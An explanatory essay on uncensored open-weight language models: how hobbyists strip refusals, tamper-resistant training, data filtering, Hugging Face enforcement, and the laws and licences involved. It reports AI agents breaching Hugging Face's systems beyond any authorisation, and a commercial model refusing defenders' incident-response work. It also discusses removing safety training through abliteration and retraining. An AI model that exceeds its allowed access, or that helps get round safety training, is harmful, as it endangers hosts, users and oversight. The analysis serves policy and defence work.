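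OpenAI responded to the prospect of uncensored copies by taking more precautions. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. By then, any developer could expect hobbyists to remove a new model's refusals within days. OpenAI filtered some material about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons out of the training data and trained the models to refuse harmful requests. Before the release, it also retrained a version for harmful purposes to find out how dangerous an altered copy might be, and judged that even this version did not reach its threshold for high risk.

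Many hobbyists found gpt-oss irritatingly cautious, and uncensored copies soon appeared, but OpenAI itself chose to release such a cautious model. Contrary to what the erosion view predicts, hobbyists made the company more careful, because it tested for what they were likely to do.

Other developers may have quietly relaxed their refusals of harmful requests because users were leaving for uncensored copies, and they would have little reason to announce it. But competition from rivals' less cautious models seems a more likely cause, since a developer loses more users to a rival's popular model than to a hobbyist's altered copy of its own. Paying customers can also get an uncensored model without changing any developer's policy, as Venice.ai did when it commissioned its own Dolphin model.

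## What developers, hosting sites and governments can change

Developers, producers, redistributors and hosting sites all handle an uncensored model before most people chat with it. Any of them could slow its spread, but hardly anyone can once people have saved the file to their own disks.

### Safety training built to survive alteration

Ordinary safety training rewards a model for refusing as it is now, and does nothing to make it keep refusing after someone changes its parameters. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi, Phan and colleagues, including Hendrycks, tried to train for this directly. Their method simulates an attempt to retrain the model for harmful purposes, measures how harmful the altered copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the same attempt would achieve less. It repeats this many times. In simplified form, it looks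 for parameters $\theta$ that make

$$\mathrm{E}_a\big[H(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda\, C(\theta)$$

as small as possible. Here $a$ is a simulated attack, $a(\theta)$ is the model after that attack, $H$ is how harmful the altered model is, and $C$ is how much ordinary ability the unaltered model has lost. The developer chooses $\lambda$ according to how much loss is acceptable.

The team reported that its safeguards survived hundreds of steps of retraining. But the training optimizes average resistance to attacks that the developer thought to simulate, and an attacker can try others.

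*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews later tests of several defences. The table gives the attacks' success rates, roughly the share of harmful requests that a model answers after the attack.

| Defence | Model | Success without the defence | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against a simulated loss of refusal | Llama 3 (8B) | 53% | 10% |
| Decoys that mislead abliteration software | Llama 3 (8B) | 88.7% | 18% |
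| Defences against retraining, tested with abliteration | Llama 3.1 (8B) | 99% | 79–98% |

The first two defences did well against the kind of attack they were designed to stop. The defences in the last row barely helped, because the attacker switched from retraining to abliteration and could make many attempts. Young also warns that small changes to an attack can reverse a finding that a safeguard is durable.

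Developers have to build their defences before they release the weights, but producers can then study those weights for years, using tools that didn't exist at release. Only one producer has to succeed, because everyone else can copy the file. A defence that stops 99 producers out of 100 may therefore do little more than delay the supply of uncensored models.

Delaying uncensored copies by even a few months would help, because people who care only a little about refusals would probably use the new model as released instead of waiting. Developers don't seem to have achieved this yet, since Young found that newer releases are not uniformly harder to strip of their refusals than older ones.

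Another defence in Young's review is to train the model so that, once someone removes its refusals, it gives false answers to most hazardous requests. This could frustrate a would-be poisoner, who has no safe way to check the answer. It would also mislead a toxicologist who had downloaded the uncensored copy for legitimate work, and false safety information can hurt people.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

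Developers can also make an altered copy less dangerous, whether or not it refuses, by filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed text that could help someone make biological weapons. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then a classifier to select which of these to drop. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training. The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated tasks but had learned little about the missing topics.

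The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, very roughly the length of 2,500 books. The filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times better than the comparison defences, which were added after pre-training.

Filtering training data still works after someone removes a model's refusals, because removing them can't supply facts the model never learned. Hartford defended uncensored models on the grounds that the information is already in the base model, but that isn't true of information that was filtered out. Someone who wants to restore it has to find the missing material and train the model on it, and by then they already have much of what they wanted from the model.

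Filtering also has the advantage that user demand barely selects against its effects. Users with very different purposes all have a reason to remove refusals, but hardly any would notice that a model knows little about enhancing pathogens. Redistributors will therefore pass on this gap in knowledge without meaning to.

However, filtering training data helps only with harms that depend on specialised knowledge. A phishing message is an ordinary persuasive email with a dishonest purpose, and a developer can't remove persuasive writing from the training data without ruining the model. The same goes for most of what people appear to do with uncensored models, including erotica. Hacking is a harder case, because finding a flaw in software takes much the same skill whether the aim is to exploit or repair it.

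O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could still use dangerous information they were given, for instance through a search tool. A model that can browse the web may therefore recover some of what the filter removed, but only if it is available online. It is also unclear how well filtering would work on much larger models, which might work out some of the missing facts from general biology. And filtering does nothing about models that are already public or developers who choose not to filter.

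Filtering also hurts some legitimate users. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, quoted by WXXI News, features that help medicine or research can also serve harmful purposes, and it can be hard to tell the two kinds of use apart after a release. A vaccine researcher may need the knowledge that a filter removes. They could use a closed model with access controls, or give the filtered model the relevant papers.

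Before releasing a model, a developer can test what an uncensored copy could do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Under a stricter proposal, every developer of a highly capable open-weight model would try to remove its refusals, publish the findings, and restrict the release if the attempt succeeds and the altered model is dangerous. Hobbyists already try to remove refusals within hours of each release, so the attempt would take developers little effort. Judging how dangerous the altered model is would take longer and require specialists.

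### Hugging Face's rules and how it enforces them

Hugging Face's rules mostly concern what a file is for. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an analysis by a service that tracks companies' terms, describes an absolute ban on sexual material involving minors and on anything illegal. Before uploading content that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, users must take steps to reduce that risk. Another quoted clause bans content designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or to transmit or generate malicious code. Hugging Face can delete files and close accounts. It can also lower a file's ranking, according to ConductAtlas' reading of the policy text dated April 2025.

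A model that its maker built and advertised for break-ins would fall under these rules. A general-purpose uncensored model is less clearly a violation, because although it will write malicious code on request, so will some original models when the user gives a respectable reason. Lin and colleagues treat publishing uncensored models as a breach of the policy. Hugging Face evidently doesn't enforce it that way, since thousands of entries use the word "uncensored". It could become stricter, because according to ConductAtlas the policy also lets it act against content outside the listed categories.

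Lin and colleagues report that Hugging Face had flagged 16.5 percent of the uncensored models on their list as violations, but they counted models with the "not for all audiences" label. Uploaders can add this label themselves, as ConductAtlas explains, and it makes visitors click through a warning. Many of the labels may come from people who make erotic role-play models and describe them honestly. The 16.5 percent is therefore not a count of violations. It can't measure removals either, because models that Hugging Face had already deleted would not be on the list.

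Hugging Face's enforcement depends heavily on complaints. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (June 2023), the company promised to encourage users and uploaders to settle conflicts together, and said it would intervene "only when necessary". Reporting a model opens a public discussion on the site, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. This process may suit a dispute over a missing credit or a broken file, but it works badly for uncensored models, because most people who visit such a model's page want what it offers, and the people a fraudster might use it to harm never see the page.

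Hugging Face has been slow to act even when the victims are easy to identify. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* described image models that people could use to make sexual pictures of celebrities and others. The models were still available more than a week later, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, although they conflict with the 2023 policy, which made consent a core value. The company is therefore unlikely to act quickly on a chat model whose likely victims nobody can identify.

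Hugging Face acted much faster against malware. Dobler (2026), in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware*, reports that the site blocked five models carrying hidden malicious commands. According to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on the site on 26 November and published the findings the next day. By 28 November Hugging Face had disabled the five, which people had downloaded 2,428 times, but one copy was still available on Ollama. Two of the five claimed to be uncensored, so demand for such models also gives criminals a way to infect the people who download them.

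Malware is easier to police than uncensored models because software can find it by inspecting a file, and nobody defends it. Hugging Face already has a partner that scans models for malicious code, according to a page by Australia's online safety regulator (eSafety, *Hugging Face*). But someone has to run a model and ask it questions to find out whether it refuses. Lin and colleagues considered this infeasible for the whole site, since each model takes at least ten minutes to install. At ten minutes each, installing the 17,104 candidates in their study would take about 119 days on one machine, or three days on 40. That is a lot for a university team, but a company that hosts millions of models could manage it.

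Deciding what to do with the results would be harder. Base models also refuse little, so banning every model that complies would remove some models that AI researchers commonly use. The site would need a narrower rule, perhaps one against copies whose makers deliberately removed refusals of the most dangerous requests.

### Whether removing a few redistributors would help

10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the supply of uncensored models. Three accounts made 52 percent of the 8,164 repackaged copies, while the 22 busiest producers made only 31 percent of the uncensored models. The third-largest redistributor says it belongs to the same team as the largest, and together the two made 40 percent of the copies. If that team stopped accepting requests for uncensored models, the supply of ready-to-run copies would fall sharply, at least for a while.

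Deleting all three accounts would still leave 3,959 copies, slightly more than one per uncensored model on average. Some models have many copies and others have none, so people would lose easy access to some models but have little trouble getting others. Deletion would also remove models that aren't uncensored. The third-largest redistributor has converted more than 26,000 models, including 364 uncensored ones, so closing its account would remove about 70 other models for each uncensored one. A host could avoid this by deleting only the uncensored files.

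Triangle104, the second-largest redistributor, had made 936 copies, or 11 percent of the total. After 10a Labs collected its data, the account and its models disappeared from Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the site or the owner removed them. 10a Labs says that copies of the files persist elsewhere, and concludes more generally that removing a producer's uploads does little to reduce availability. The case is good evidence that deleting a model doesn't eliminate it. But 10a Labs doesn't count the surviving copies or measure whether fewer people used these models afterwards, so there is almost no evidence here of how much harder the models became to find.

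Committed users can move a large collection from one site to another. The image models that 404 Media found had come from Civitai, a site that announced in May 2025 that it would ban them. Its users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded more than 5,000 models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Uncensored language models have also spread across sites, without a ban to prompt it. Of those on Lin and colleagues' list, 2,473 were also on the sharing site OpenCSG and 1,670 on ModelScope.

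However, the people who archive 5,000 models are not typical users. Many programmers seem to use Dolphin mainly because Ollama's library offers it. If a programmer has only a weak preference for fewer refusals, a small inconvenience may lead them to use the original model instead. Changing what Ollama lists first, or ranking uncensored models lower on Hugging Face, could reduce use more than deleting a thousand obscure files would. Nobody has tested this, and neither change would stop a determined criminal, who needs to find only one working copy.

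Other hosting sites may also refuse models that Hugging Face rejects. Lin and colleagues told six hosts about their findings, and two, OpenCSG and WiseModel, promised to improve their services in response. OpenCSG's promise matters more because it held more of the copied models than any other site the researchers checked, while WiseModel held only one.

Companies that sell access to uncensored models are easier to influence than people who give files away, because they can be identified and rely on servers and bank accounts. Civitai introduced its ban under pressure from payment processors. Processors could also put pressure on Venice.ai, Abliteration.ai and most of the 52 web services that Lin and colleagues studied, since most of those services charge their customers. This would work quickly, but it would let a few payment companies decide which lawful fiction adults may buy. Weidmann objects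 to this kind of private control.

### Laws that mostly miss the people who alter models

In late April 2026, the research consortium NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives. WXXI News reports that Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, found the software's ready availability frightening. He described it as being "on kind of the black market", but the models are on ordinary public websites and are usually legal to download.

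Federal policy has so far focused on what developers' own models can do. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release, including classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Such a review can influence whether a developer publishes the weights, but it doesn't cover changes that hobbyists make to them after release.

California came closer to addressing altered copies with SB 1047, which its legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care that neither the models nor their derivatives, including cheaply altered copies, caused catastrophic harm. Supporters of open models objected that no developer can control what strangers do with a published file. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly because it singled out large and expensive models whether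 or not anyone used them in risky settings.

The objection is strong against a rule that holds developers liable for whatever anyone does with their models, but weaker against a duty of reasonable care. A developer can't control strangers, but it can foresee that someone will remove the refusals, because someone nearly always does. It can prepare by filtering the training data, testing a copy with the refusals removed, or delaying the release.

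The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and a person who modifies a model can become a provider too. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission suggested that this should happen only when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. People who uncensor models fall far below this threshold, since they can do it for under $200 even when the model cost millions to train. The threshold is a sensible way to spare small companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but because it is based on computing, it also spares people who remove refusals.

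The Act places more obligations on the original developers. Those whose models pose what it calls systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk even if they publish the weights. A voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act lists retraining attacks among the pressures that safeguards should withstand. If regulators take this seriously, developers will have a legal reason to work on defences like those in Young's review. But 41 percent of the entries that 10a Labs found are for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are probably too small to count as systemic risks.

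A narrower kind of law depends on a model's purpose. In February 2025 the British government introduced a bill that would make it a crime to possess or supply an image generator made or adapted to create child sexual abuse material. Such a law can cover the person who alters the model, however little computing that took, without covering other altered models. But it is hard to apply to a general-purpose uncensored model, whose maker can truthfully say that it has many uses.

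Governments can also act through hosts. In 2025, after a warning from Australia's eSafety regulator, Hugging Face changed its terms of service to require uploaders to reduce the risk of people using their models to produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. A regulator in a country of fewer than 30 million people thus changed the written rules for the whole site. It is unclear whether uploaders behave differently as a result. According to eSafety, Hugging Face says it removes models that break its rules, and people have reported harmful uploads.

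### Whether anyone enforces the licences

A licence could in principle partly substitute for a law, because a developer can use it to forbid harmful uses or require that derivatives keep the same restrictions. But Laufer and colleagues found that many derivatives drop such terms, and some developers never impose them. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek released R1 under permissive licences, so someone can uncensor either model and sell access to it without breaking the licence.

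Where licences do contain restrictions, businesses often ignore them. Of the 98 uncensored models that Lin and colleagues found behind commercial web services, 25 had licences that ruled out such use. The researchers identified the models in most of these services by monitoring network traffic. Such breaches are therefore not especially hard to detect, and a company that owned one of the models could have used the same method.

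Developers publish little about enforcement. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) examined ten leading developers' practices in 2023. All ten published the uses they prohibited, but only three explained how they enforced the rules. The ten included developers of closed models, who can suspend a customer's account. A developer of an open-weight model has to find the offender and sue, possibly in another country, where it may be unclear whether the law protects model weights. No developer appears to have sued anyone for uncensoring its model. Many of the licences that web services ignore also belong to hobbyists, who can hardly afford a lawsuit.

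### What restrictions would cost defenders

Security testers object that restrictions hinder them more than they hinder attackers, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports their objection. The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent* reports that the company had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. The Hacker News' *World's Largest AI Model Repository Hugging Face Breached by Autonomous AI Agent* (2026) notes that after a commercial model refused the work, the company's defenders used GLM 5.2 on their own machines, which also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data from leaving the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

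Hugging Face complained that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while its own analysts were. OpenAI later found that its own test agents had probably carried out the attack, though Hugging Face had initially thought the attacker might have used an unrestricted open-weight model. The case is therefore weak evidence of what criminals do with uncensored copies.

The incident is a strong argument against banning open-weight models, but a much weaker one against restricting uncensored copies, because GLM 5.2 did the job with its safety training intact. Some testers do need a model that will write a working attack. A host could check their identities before giving them access, as laboratories do before sharing dangerous samples. This would be a nuisance for independent researchers, who have no employer to vouch for them, and it would fail once any approved user leaked the weights. A company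 can avoid such leaks by running the model on its own servers, but customers then have to share their data with that company, which Hugging Face was glad not to do.

Security defenders would be at less of a disadvantage if commercial models could distinguish incident reports from attacks. This would also remove one of the better reasons for wanting an uncensored model, without anyone having to remove existing copies.
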